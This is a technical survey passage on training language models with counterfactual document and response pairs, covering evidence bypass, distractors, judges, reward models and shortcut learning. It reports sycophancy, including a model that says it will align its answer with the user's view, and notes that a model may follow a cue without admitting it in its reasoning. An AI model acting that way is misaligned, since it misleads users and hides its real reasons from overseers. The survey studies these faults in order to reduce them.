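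Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose that naming a wrong year lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% in short documents and from 60% to 40% in padded ones. In percentage points, the effect is twice as large with padding. But the odds of a right answer fall from 9 to 4 in short documents and from 1.5 to 0.67 in padded ones. Both are divided by 2.25, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. The builder should choose the scale before seeing the results and be wary of an interaction that appears on only one scale.

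Estimating an interaction also takes more data. For each question, the builder subtracts the effect in the short version from the effect in the padded version, then calculates the interval from those differences. If each effect has a margin of 4.3 points and the two vary independently, the interaction has a margin of about 6 points. Reducing it to 4.3 would take 800 questions instead of 400.

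## Training a model on the pairs

If a training set contains the Harlow question only with the document that gives 1931, a model can learn to answer it either by reading the document or by memorizing the answer, and the training loss doesn't favour reading over memorizing.

Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any training set in which each question occurs with only one document. Let f be a policy that reads document Dᵢ and assigns a probability to each possible answer to question qᵢ. A second policy, g, never reads a document and assigns those answers the same probabilities as f does after reading Dᵢ. Because qᵢ never occurs with another document, f and g agree on every training example and have the same loss. Training on full reasoning traces doesn't help, since g can also copy f's probability for every word of a trace.

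A second document with a different answer separates the two policies. Suppose a policy that ignores the document gives 1931 the probability p₀ and 1948 the probability p₁. Its average loss over the two documents is

−½(ln p₀ + ln p₁) = −ln √(p₀p₁) ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The inequality holds because √(p₀p₁) is at most (p₀ + p₁)/2, and p₀ + p₁ is at most 1. A policy that always gives the same answer to a question is right for at most one of the two documents. With K documents that support K different answers, the minimum average loss for such a policy becomes ln K and its maximum accuracy becomes 1/K. A policy that uses the documents can be right every time, with a loss close to zero.

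The proofs show what the training data can distinguish, but not what a model will learn from it. A model may learn to read documents without training on any pairs, and pairs rule out only policies that ignore the document. A model that returns the first year in the text still gives the correct answer for both Harlow documents, so training also needs edits that don't change the label.

### The evidence-bypass experiment

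Xu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training makes a model rely less on its documents. They used QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers, and tested on different papers from those used in training. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher for distillation was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. They also measured bypass, the share of originally correct answers that the model keeps after an answer-changing edit:

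bypass = P(old answer on the edited document | right answer on the original)

The last row of the table is their remedy, which trains on pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited documents | Bypass | Abstention after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| Short answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Teacher's reasoning, where its answer was right | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
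| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Paired distillation | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |

In the first four rows, every rise in accuracy on the original papers comes with more bypass and less abstention. A builder who chose a training method by its accuracy on ordinary questions would choose on-policy distillation, which harmed the use of evidence most.

The bypass rates cover different questions for each model, but the changes in accuracy cover the same questions. Distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the original papers and lowered it by 5.3 points on the edited ones, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 5.1 to 12.4). On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions taken from peer reviews, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the originals and fell by 2.6 on the edited papers. The student's explanations also became less reliable, with the share of its relevant claims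 that the paper supported falling from 69.8% to 57.0%.

Distillation raised bypass by 5 points in the quarter of questions where the student's earlier preference for the original answer was weakest, and by 20 points in the quarter where it was strongest. We would expect this pattern if distillation had partly trained the student to rely on its existing preferences, but Xu and colleagues do not treat the association as proof of a mechanism.

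### The paired margin loss

Paired distillation gives the student both documents in the same training step. The student writes a response to each, the teacher corrects both responses, and an extra loss compares the two possible answers. Let x⁰ be the question with the original document and x¹ the question with the edited one, and let a⁰ and a¹ be the answers they support. Write s(a|x) for the average log-probability per token that the student gives to answer a. The extra loss is

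L = [m − s(a⁰|x⁰) + s(a¹|x⁰)]₊ + [m − s(a¹|x¹) + s(a⁰|x¹)]₊

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The margin m, set to 0.2, is the lead that each document's own answer must have over the other one. The table shows invented scores for the Harlow pair.

| Document | Score of 1931 | Score of 1948 | Lead of the supported answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1931) | −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
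| Edited (1948) | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The original document adds no loss, because 1931 already leads by more than 0.2. 1931 also leads with the edited document, so training raises the score of 1948 and lowers the score of 1931 for that document. A model that ignored the documents would have the same two scores in both rows. Any lead in one row would be an equal deficit in the other, so the loss could not fall below 2m, or 0.4.

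Even a loss of zero guarantees only that the supported answer scores higher than the other candidate on the training pairs. The student can still give a third answer when it writes freely.

Compared with ordinary distillation, the paired version recovered 66% of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals. Across both datasets and two sizes of student, it recovered 54% to 66% of the lost accuracy. But the student was still worse than before any training on all three evidence measures in the first table: accuracy on edited papers, bypass and abstention. The paired loss limited the damage from distillation, but these results don't show that it can make a model use evidence better than it did originally.

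### What the edited documents contribute

To find out which part of the method mattered, Xu and colleagues added its components separately.

| Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited documents | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on originals only | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on both documents | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Distillation on both, plus training on the short answers | 52.5% | 40.9% | 26.7% |
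| Distillation on both, plus the margin loss | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Short answers only, both documents | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% |

Adding the edited documents alone cut bypass by 8.6 points but did not raise accuracy on them. The student repeated the old answer less often but did not find the new one more often, so reporting only bypass would have made the method look successful. Accuracy on edited documents rose only when the loss also encoded which answer each document supported. The amount of data doesn't explain these differences, because ordinary distillation used two separate documents for every pair.

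Two other results weaken the case for pairs. Training on short answers *without* pairs gave 43.8% accuracy on edited papers and 23.7% bypass. Both figures are slightly better than those for short answers with pairs and for the full paired method. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that pairs helped this simpler kind of training. The proof shows that a model trained on unpaired data can ignore its documents, yet the model trained on unpaired short answers mostly kept using them.

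The other result comes from a version in which Xu and colleagues gave the teacher, but never the student, a hint: the exact passage that determined the answer. The student reached 60.6% on the originals and 52.6% on edited papers, with 14.8% bypass, which is far better than the paired method on all three measures. They treat this version as a reference point rather than a competing method because it relies on annotated evidence that the other methods don't use in training. But the procedure for building the pairs starts from the same annotations, so a builder who has them and plans to use distillation should try the hint first.

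### Four ways to use a pair

A builder can train on a pair in several ways, and not all of them suit both kinds of edit.

| Method | What the training rewards | Label-preserving edits | Answer-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples | Giving each version's own label | Suitable | Suitable |
| Consistency loss | Giving the same output for both versions | Suitable | Harmful |
| Preference pairs | Ranking the right answer above a chosen wrong one | Suitable | Suitable, if the ranking reverses |
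| Reinforcement learning | Giving answers that a scoring rule accepts | Suitable | Suitable, if the rule uses each version's label |

The simplest method is to add both versions of each pair to the training data as ordinary examples. Its main weakness is that people or another model often wrote the training text, so the model being trained learns a new way of writing along with the right answers and may lose some of its earlier abilities.

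A *consistency loss* penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on the two versions. A common form is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

L = Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / p(y|x′)]

Here x is the original, x′ is the edited version, and the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The builder should hold the output on the original fixed as the target. Otherwise, the model can reduce the loss by shifting its answer on the original towards the visitor's guess. The method saves the work of labelling, but without labels it also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly answers 1932 from the original document, it will learn to answer 1932 after the visitor's guess as well. A consistency loss on the documents with 1931 and 1948 would train the model to keep its answer when the date changes. The same loss on a document with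 the evidence deleted would train the model to answer without evidence.

A preference pair is one input with two answers, and training should make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For the visitor's guess, the builder prefers 1931 to 1948 both with and without the added sentence. For the changed year, the builder prefers 1931 with the original document and 1948 with the edited one. For the deletion, the builder prefers "the document does not give the year" to 1931. Unlike an ordinary example, a preference pair lets the builder specify the mistake the model is likely to make. Xu and colleagues cite Context-DPO, a 2025 method by Bi and others, as an example of training a model to prefer answers that follow the context. Their own margin loss also ranks two answers, but it compares only the short answers, not whole responses.

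In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. If every question has one document, a correct answer from memory gets the same reward as a correct answer from the text. In an answer-changing pair, the memorized answer is wrong for one of the two documents, so answering from memory no longer gets the full reward on both.

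With any of these methods, training on one kind of edit can worsen the opposite fault. Classifiers that learned to ignore synonym swaps, for example, then missed more antonyms. Training on a mixed set could use a consistency loss for the inserted guess and the padding, which should leave the answer unchanged, and labels or preferences for the changed year and the deletion, which should change it.

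### Training against distractors

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on distractors. They trained three open-weight models on questions with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither. They then tested the models on eleven benchmarks covering answering from documents, reasoning, bias and the use of software tools. Each test input contained a random document, an unrelated conversation, or a misleading passage that a language model had written for that question. The table shows average scores on inputs with misleading passages.

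| Model | No training | Added examples | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus reward for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Training on added examples lowered the average score by 23% to 41% of its previous value in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor. Lee and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities while it learns new material.

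A change on one test could account for the whole of the one exception, the rise from 6.3 to 14.7. The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest of the eleven scores, and the model's score on a test of tool use in a shop rose from 0.8 to 3.9. A harmonic mean is a poor summary when one score is close to zero, so a builder should look at the separate results before crediting the training.

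Outcome rewards avoided most of the forgetting but often improved scores only slightly. They raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B by less than 2% for every type of distractor. Qwen3-4B gained between 7% and 28%, and the DeepSeek model lost 6% when the distractor was an unrelated conversation. Lee and colleagues argue that a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model found the evidence or remembered the fact.

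Their extra reward addresses this by requiring the model to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model compares this part with a reference and gives a reward of one or zero. Adding this reward did better than the outcome reward alone in all nine combinations, though with the misleading passages the advantage was only about two points for each model. The share of reasoning traces in which a distractor misled the model also fell during training. The hint to the teacher in the evidence-bypass experiment had a similar effect. In both cases, the training process received information about where the evidence was as well as which answer was right. To use the extra reward, someone must identify the helpful information for each question.

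The correct answer stays the same in all of these test inputs, so the results can't show whether the trained models became obstinate, meaning that they keep an answer when it should change. Adding documents in which a change to the helpful information also changes the correct answer would test that.

### Moving the evidence in padded inputs

If the evidence always comes first in padded training documents, a model can learn another shortcut, answering from the first passage and ignoring the rest. The argument about f and g applies again, because a policy that reads everything gives the same answer on every training example as one that reads only the first passage.

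*Position-perturbed training* removes this shortcut. The builder makes several copies of each padded input, with the evidence near the start, in the middle or near the end, and trains the model to give the same answer to all of them. If the evidence appears equally often in each of K places and no other passage contains the answer, a model that reads only one place will find the evidence in only 1/K of the inputs. For the Harlow document, which has five possible places, that is one input in five.

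The amount of padding should vary independently of where the evidence appears. If long inputs always have their evidence at the end, the model can learn to rely on the end of any long input. The set also needs short, unpadded inputs so that the model can still answer ordinary questions. Since the edits preserve the label, a consistency loss works here too, with the model's output on the short version as the target.

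Moving the evidence treats only the part of the loss that comes from position, not the shortened reasoning that padding also causes.

### Resisting an opinion or admitting its influence

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the consistency approach to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt the user's view. The model first answers a clean prompt. Training then teaches it to give the same response when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. A second version matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its written output. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount. The version that matches outputs worked better against jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

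Because the training responses come from the current model, they don't teach it the habits of an older or weaker one. This should reduce the risk of the forgetting that Lee and colleagues found with added examples. But the method assumes that the cue is irrelevant. If an expert's opinion is real evidence, training a model to ignore it would make the model's answers worse.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the same kind of pair for a different purpose. They do not try to stop a model from following a cue. They train it to admit in its reasoning when the cue has changed its answer, and not to claim an influence that was absent. The method works as follows:

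1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the model would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state what the cue did. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
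4. Training makes the reasoning that passed more likely and the reasoning that failed less likely.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's view in its reasoning but justified the same answer on other grounds, without admitting that the view had influenced it. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that most people would call the act wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with the user. Hase and Potts count this as a success because the model disclosed the opinion's influence, although under consistency training it would be a failure because the opinion still decided the answer.

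On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, before training the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed, and after training it detected 87%. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other cases. Its predictions did not improve when it saw only the model's answers, so the gain came from the reasoning. The training usually lowered accuracy on the tasks by one or two points.

Rewriting the reasoning also worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward. Hase and Potts combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one score, √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)). Rewriting reached a score of 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours. Unlike rewriting, reinforcement learning also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 to 187 words. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because cues *against* an answer, such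 as a note marking one option as incorrect, remained hard. The score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

The two kinds of training may conflict. Consistency training uses a response to the clean prompt as its target, which never mentions the cue. The trained model may therefore be less likely to mention a cue in its reasoning when it still follows one. A builder who uses consistency training should check for remaining influence by comparing answers with and without the cue rather than relying on the model's explanations.

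### Pairs for judges and reward models

Many systems use a small model as a judge to decide whether a response meets some criterion, such as containing no invented facts. Ordinary training data contain responses that answer different questions and differ in topic, length and style as well as in whether they meet the criterion. The judge may therefore learn to judge by one of those other features instead.

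Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, train a small judge model on data that includes a second response for each labelled one. A language model writes the second response by changing the first so that the opposite label applies. Another model compares the two, once in each order, and the pair enters the training set only if both verdicts match the intended labels. The judge trains on both single responses and pairs, but after training it evaluates only single responses.

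The researchers trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria. The average F1 score, which here balances performance on the two labels, was 74.5 without training, 87.9 after training on single responses and 90.4 after training on both single responses and pairs. Training on pairs alone reached only 75.9, so the pairs helped very little unless they were combined with single responses. Averaging the weights of two judges, one trained on single responses and the other on pairs, gave 86.6.

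The 2.5-point gain may not come entirely from the counterfactual design, because the combined training set is also larger and contains knowledge from the two models that wrote and checked the new responses. A fairer comparison would add the same number of rewritten responses, either as single items or in pairs that differ in many ways at once. The published spread comes from running each trained judge ten times, so it does not include the variation between training runs.

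For reward models, training on edited responses directly had the opposite result. DynaCF uses its edited responses mainly to measure how far the reward model depends on surface features such as headings. If the model gives the better response a reward R⁺ and the worse one R⁻, the usual training loss is

−ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(R⁺ − R⁻)))]

which falls as the better response's lead grows. DynaCF records how much this lead changes when the better response loses its surface features, and adds a penalty if the worse response then wins. Call the result s. The example's weight in training is 1 − s, but never less than 0.1. If removing the headings cuts the lead from 1.2 to 0.7, then s is 0.5 and the example counts half as much. The model therefore learns less from examples in which the headings explain much of its preference.

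Liu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, which includes hard items where surface features are a poor guide to quality. Accuracy on these items rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model based on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the easy items hardly changed. Guessing between two responses would be right half the time, so the smaller model was no longer systematically misled but still did no better than chance on the hard items.

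When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, lower than the 69.0% from ordinary training. Measuring a reward model before it has learned any preferences can't show which shortcuts it will later use. Recalculating the weights throughout training raised accuracy to 73.1% and took about 12% more computation.

Adding the edited responses as extra training examples lowered that 73.1% to 72.6%, and giving them more weight lowered it to 71.8%. The result probably differs from the judges' because the edits were of a different kind. Rewriting a response so that it no longer meets the criterion shows a judge what the criterion depends on. Removing the headings doesn't change which response is better, so the new example is nearly a copy of the old one, plus any damage from the edit.

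### Editing the input instead of retraining

Builders who can't retrain a model can sometimes remove a shortcut from each input as it arrives. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this for classification. Suppose a model guesses a person's occupation from a short biography and relies partly on gender. An editing model writes one version of the biography for each gender and leaves everything else alone. The classifier scores every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

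f(x) = Σ wₛ M(τ(x, s))

Here s is a possible value of the shortcut, τ(x, s) is the text edited to have that value, M is the classifier's probability, and the weights wₛ add up to one. With fixed weights and perfect edits, the original gender can't affect the result, because the classifier scores the same set of versions whichever gender the biography started with.

Suppose the evidence in a biography supports an 80% probability that the person is a surgeon. If the classifier's bias adds 1 to the log-odds for a man and subtracts 1 for a woman, it will output 92% for a man and 60% for a woman. Averaging the two predictions gives 76% for either gender, slightly below 80% because the shifts cancel in log-odds but not in probabilities. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights ranks the inputs in the same order as the best possible predictor that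 ignores the shortcut, though the probabilities may still be slightly wrong.

Weights that match how often each version would occur in the training data can correct this. The researchers estimate these weights from the probability that the language model gives to each edited text. The estimate is wrong if one version reads less naturally for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so they first run three checks on unlabelled inputs and use equal weights if any check fails. Across two benchmarks and six models, the combined procedure did better than other methods that work without retraining, and often performed nearly as well as models trained on balanced data.

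The method needs one prediction for every version and an extra model to write the edits. The builder must also know the shortcut in advance and be able to alter it without changing the evidence. A visitor's guess is easy to remove or replace with a different year. A passage about the Marlow bridge is harder to edit, because the editor must first recognize that it describes the wrong bridge, which the main model failed to do. Editing can't help when the evidence is missing, because changing the visitor's guess won't put the opening year back into the document.

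## Testing whether the training helps beyond the edits it used

Suppose a builder trains a model on thousands of pairs in which the edited version adds a sentence such as "The answer is 1948" after the document. The prompt tells the model to use only the document, so the original answer stays right. Before training, the model often gives the year from the added sentence, and afterwards it almost never does. It may have learned to check answers against the document, or it may have learned to skip any sentence that begins "The answer is". Testing it on more pairs of the same kind won't show which, because both habits lead to the right answer.

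### A ladder of held-out tests

Five tests can distinguish between the two habits, each test further from the training data than the last. The table gives made-up error rates for a model that has learned little more than to skip the phrase.

| Test | Example | Errors, before → after training | What a drop in errors would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same edit | "The answer is 1962" after a document about a lighthouse | 40% → 3% | The model did not just memorize the training items |
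| New wording | "A visitor once guessed that it opened in 1948" | 35% → 31% | The effect doesn't depend on one phrase |
| Different edit, same weakness | "The Marlow bridge opened in 1948" | 30% → 29% | The model relies less on named answers in general |
| Different weakness | The opening year is deleted | 50% → 51% | The model checks the evidence more carefully in general |
| Natural inputs | Real letters and forum threads in which somebody gets a date wrong | 12% → 12% | The training helps in ordinary use |

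Someone who ran only the first test would report that training had removed almost all of the weakness. How far the tests must go beyond the training edits depends on the claim. Training against named answers can be worthwhile even if the model still answers when the evidence is missing, but that result would not support a claim that the model has learned to read more carefully. Natural inputs also need checking, because if most of the forum threads contain "The answer is", a gain on them shows no more than a gain on the first test.

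All five tests need a second model for comparison, trained on the same number of unedited examples. Any further training can change a model's accuracy, so the gain from the pairs is the difference between the two trained models. Without this comparison, the early results make counterfactual training look much more effective than it is. Dixit and colleagues included one when they tested the edits GPT-3 had helped write.

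### Early gains and a null result

The film-review classifier's rise from 55.7% to 92.0% on rewritten reviews shows only that the training helps on edits of the same kind, since the same crowd wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, reports that models trained on such pairs also appear to rely less on irrelevant words and to do better on text from other sources.

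Kaushik and colleagues had also asked workers to take sentence pairs from SNLI and edit only one sentence in each. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa separately on three sets: 1,700 original pairs, those originals plus their edits (8,300 pairs in total), and 8,300 unedited pairs. They tested all three versions on MNLI, which has the same task but draws its text from a much wider range of sources than SNLI's photo captions.

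A model trained on the 1,700 originals plus the edits did better than one trained on the originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edits helped because they added data. They were less varied than the ordinary pairs, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200, because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, so there is little reason to pay for edits as training data.

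One test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the right answer unchanged. The model trained on edits did worse on this test than either of the other two models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened an existing shortcut, the link between negation words and the label "contradiction".

### Why one kind of edit can crowd out others

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how accurate edits can make a model worse. Suppose the first sentence is "Two children are eating a pizza" and the second is "Two children are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, which changes the label from "entailment" to "contradiction". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label in this pair. A model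 trained on many such pairs learns to compare verbs and ignore numbers, and it fails when the second sentence says "three children".

Nothing in the training data distinguishes a relevant feature that nobody edits from a shortcut, so the model learns to ignore both. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that training with edits can be worse than training without them if the edited features carry too little of the information that determines the label.

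They then sorted the crowd's edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs with 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on new edits of four types.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Number word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
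| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |

Training on either type of edit raised scores on that type by 4 or 5 points and lowered them on the others by 3 to 14 points. But training on insertions also helped with deletions, which are the same edit in reverse.

Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where training on word replacements beat ordinary training by 2 to 12 points on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, compared with half in the SNLI experiment. The larger share of ordinary examples may have kept the unedited features useful, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. Using more types of edit with the same amount of data also raised accuracy on MNLI. Joshi and He also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion that the crowd's edits had strengthened the negation shortcut.

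### Later gains from generated edits

If narrow edits were the problem, more varied ones should help. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to fill in blanks in SNLI sentences so that the label would change. A program removed edits that relied on negation words or copied the other sentence, and a second model kept only those that made the new label much more likely. Human annotators found that about 83% of the edits had the intended label, the same as for the crowd's edits. The wording was also far more varied than in the crowd's edits.

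A model trained on DISCO's 75,000 examples was more accurate than one trained on 100,000 ordinary examples, so the amount of data can't explain the gains. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.2% and from 79.1% to 79.5% on the two hard portions of MNLI, and from 73.4% to 79.1% on QNLI, a set built from reading-comprehension questions. On HANS, which tests whether a model assumes that sentences with the same words agree, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.7%. A model trained on WANLI, another GPT-3 dataset but one without counterfactual pairs, reached 89.4% on the same test.

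DISCO reports an average gain of 6.5 points on seven robustness tests when its examples are added to the ordinary ones, but a plain average of the seven published scores gives a gain of 5.1. Some of the gain may come from the filtering model's knowledge of the task, which the ordinary examples lack, or from starting with SNLI items that are ambiguous for models. Adding filtered GPT-3 examples written from scratch, instead of edits, would help separate these causes.

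*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) tested looser edits. Given a film review, its program wrote one with the opposite sentiment that had to mention the same things, such as the film and its source material, but could otherwise differ freely. With training sets of equal size, using one version of these edits instead of ordinary reviews alone raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon product reviews and from 77.9% to 78.7% on Twitter posts, and left it almost unchanged on Yelp reviews. The smallest automatic edits lowered all three scores. Reviews written with no requirement to match the original did worse than the loose edits on every test but one, so the pairing helped somewhat.

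In a check of 50 of these edits, only about half changed the sentiment as intended, so they could help with training but were too unreliable to use as a test. When Howard and colleagues generated more of them, accuracy kept rising on expert-written edits of film reviews but levelled off on Amazon reviews. A builder who measured only the film reviews would have kept adding data without noticing that it had stopped helping on Amazon reviews.

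These later results answer part of the objection from the null result. Training on varied edits can work better than training on the same amount of ordinary data, but the gains on new kinds of text are usually a few points, much smaller than the gains on edits similar to those used in training. All of this work used small classifiers, so we can infer little about how large the gains would be for large generative models.

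### When the edits cover only some shortcuts

Most datasets contain several shortcuts, and a builder will rarely know them all. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out what happens when training covers only some of them. A shortcut is *covered* if the edits make it point to right and wrong labels equally often. The theory treats the model as a weighted vote. If a feature points to the right answer in a share ρ of the training data, its vote has the strength

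s = ln [ρ / (1 − ρ)]

After training, covered shortcuts no longer affect the model's answer. The model is right when the evidence and the uncovered shortcuts that point to the right answer together outweigh the uncovered shortcuts that point to the wrong one.

Suppose a model must choose between 1931 and 1948. The evidence has a strength of 2, the habit of choosing the last year in the text has a strength of 3, and the habit of choosing the year nearest the word "opened" has a strength of 1.5. The table shows the right answer's lead over the wrong one, which is negative when the model is wrong.

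| Where the shortcuts point | Neither covered | "Nearest" covered | "Last" covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the right year | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only "last" to the wrong year | 0.5 | **−1** | 3.5 |
| Only "nearest" to the wrong year | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both to the wrong year | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Covering "nearest" makes the model fail on items in the second row that it used to get right. In this theory, "nearest" had happened to counteract the vote from "last" on those items. The strength of that vote hasn't changed, although the model now appears to rely more on "last". Image researchers call this the *Whac-a-Mole* effect. The worst row still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that covering another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group. Covering "last" alone makes every row positive, so the strongest shortcut should be covered first.

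Validators also make mistakes. The harmful mistake is to accept an edit that changed the right answer while the old label stayed. If p is the share of items in which the evidence points to the label, and R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts, every group stays correct only while the share of such edits is below

δ* = [p − 1/(1 + e^(−R))] / (2p − 1)

In the example, p is 0.88. The limit is about 8% with "last" covered and "nearest" uncovered, and 50% with both covered. Nearly one in five of Levy and colleagues' unchecked edits were wrong, an error rate that would exceed the first limit but not the second.

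The limit can fall almost to zero when the shortcuts that the edits don't cover are always right in training and the model trains until it fits every example. For example, a bad edit might change the evidence to 1948 but leave the label as 1931, while one of these shortcuts also points to 1931. The model can then fit the example only by following the shortcut. In Alavi's simulation, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. Penalizing large weights during training restored some tolerance for bad edits.

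Most of the experiments use images. In one, a classifier had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial marks, such as a coloured border, that usually agreed with the label. Training the classifier to ignore four of the marks lowered its accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four disagreed with the label. Across the 15 groups of pictures where only marks left out of the training disagreed with the label, accuracy fell significantly in 11 and improved in none. Learning to ignore some shortcuts therefore gave the classifier no general resistance to shortcuts.

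A second experiment used photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were the shortcuts. When the edits covered only the background, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs with a misleading watermark, but rose from 66.5% to 93.4% for the worst group. When 5% of the accepted edits also had the wrong bird, accuracy for the worst group fell back to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that this setting would tolerate up to 10% bad edits, and revised the limit to 3% after allowing for the unequal numbers of land and water birds. Bad edits did more harm when the training included a consistency loss, which is unsuitable for edits that change the answer.

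The predictions also depend on editing every training input. When Alavi edited only half of them, the model still relied somewhat on covered shortcuts, and 35% of the predicted losses occurred, compared with 98% when all were edited. Training on pairs normally keeps the original inputs, so both its gains and its losses may be smaller.

The one test on language supports using many kinds of edit. Models trained on MNLI with all 12 available kinds scored 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62% to 63% when a program chose which kinds to use and 59.0% after ordinary training.

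### Which of two features a model learns

If a builder can't cover every feature, it helps to know which ones a model is likely to pick up. An experiment from August 2026 tested this with 37 features of a text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contains a lie. Each pair of features gives four combinations. In one case, a model trained to tell Spanish code from English prose then had to classify the other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code. It grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code, so it had learned the language rather than the presence of code.

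The experiment ran 1,326 such contests with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. A single strength rating for each feature, like a chess player's rating, predicted the winner in 92.4% of held-out pairs. Language and odd spellings were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a model trained to recognize sycophancy will readily learn another feature that happens to coincide with it.

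The training set from the start of this section leaves two cells of its own grid empty:

| | Sentence begins "The answer is" | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| The document doesn't support it | In training | Missing |
| The document supports it | Missing | In training |

The opening phrase is easy to detect, but whether the document supports the answer is not, so we should expect the model to learn the phrase. The builder can fix this by filling the two missing cells, one with "A visitor once guessed that it opened in 1948" and the other with "The answer is 1931, as the plaque confirms." In a larger set, the builder can list the features that coincide with the label and fill the missing cells for the strongest ones first. Features that don't coincide with the label are a lower priority, however strong they are.

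The builder should measure each feature's strength on the model and training method in question. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations ranked features in an order only weakly related to the ranking from full training. For some pairs of features, the one the model learned also depended on how they were combined. The model learned mood from confident happy texts and hedged sad ones, but confidence from confident sad texts and hedged happy ones. Automated tools ran much of the experiment without a detailed code review, and the write-up gives its overall story roughly an 80% chance of being correct. The experiment is a good reason to test for strong surface features, but its ranking needs confirmation.

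Flip rates are a poor measure of strength. In Alavi's pictures with eight marks, changing one mark seldom changed the answer because the other seven together had more influence on it. A search based on flips found no marks in three of five runs, while one based on changes in log-odds found all eight in every run.

### Predicting an influence and resisting it

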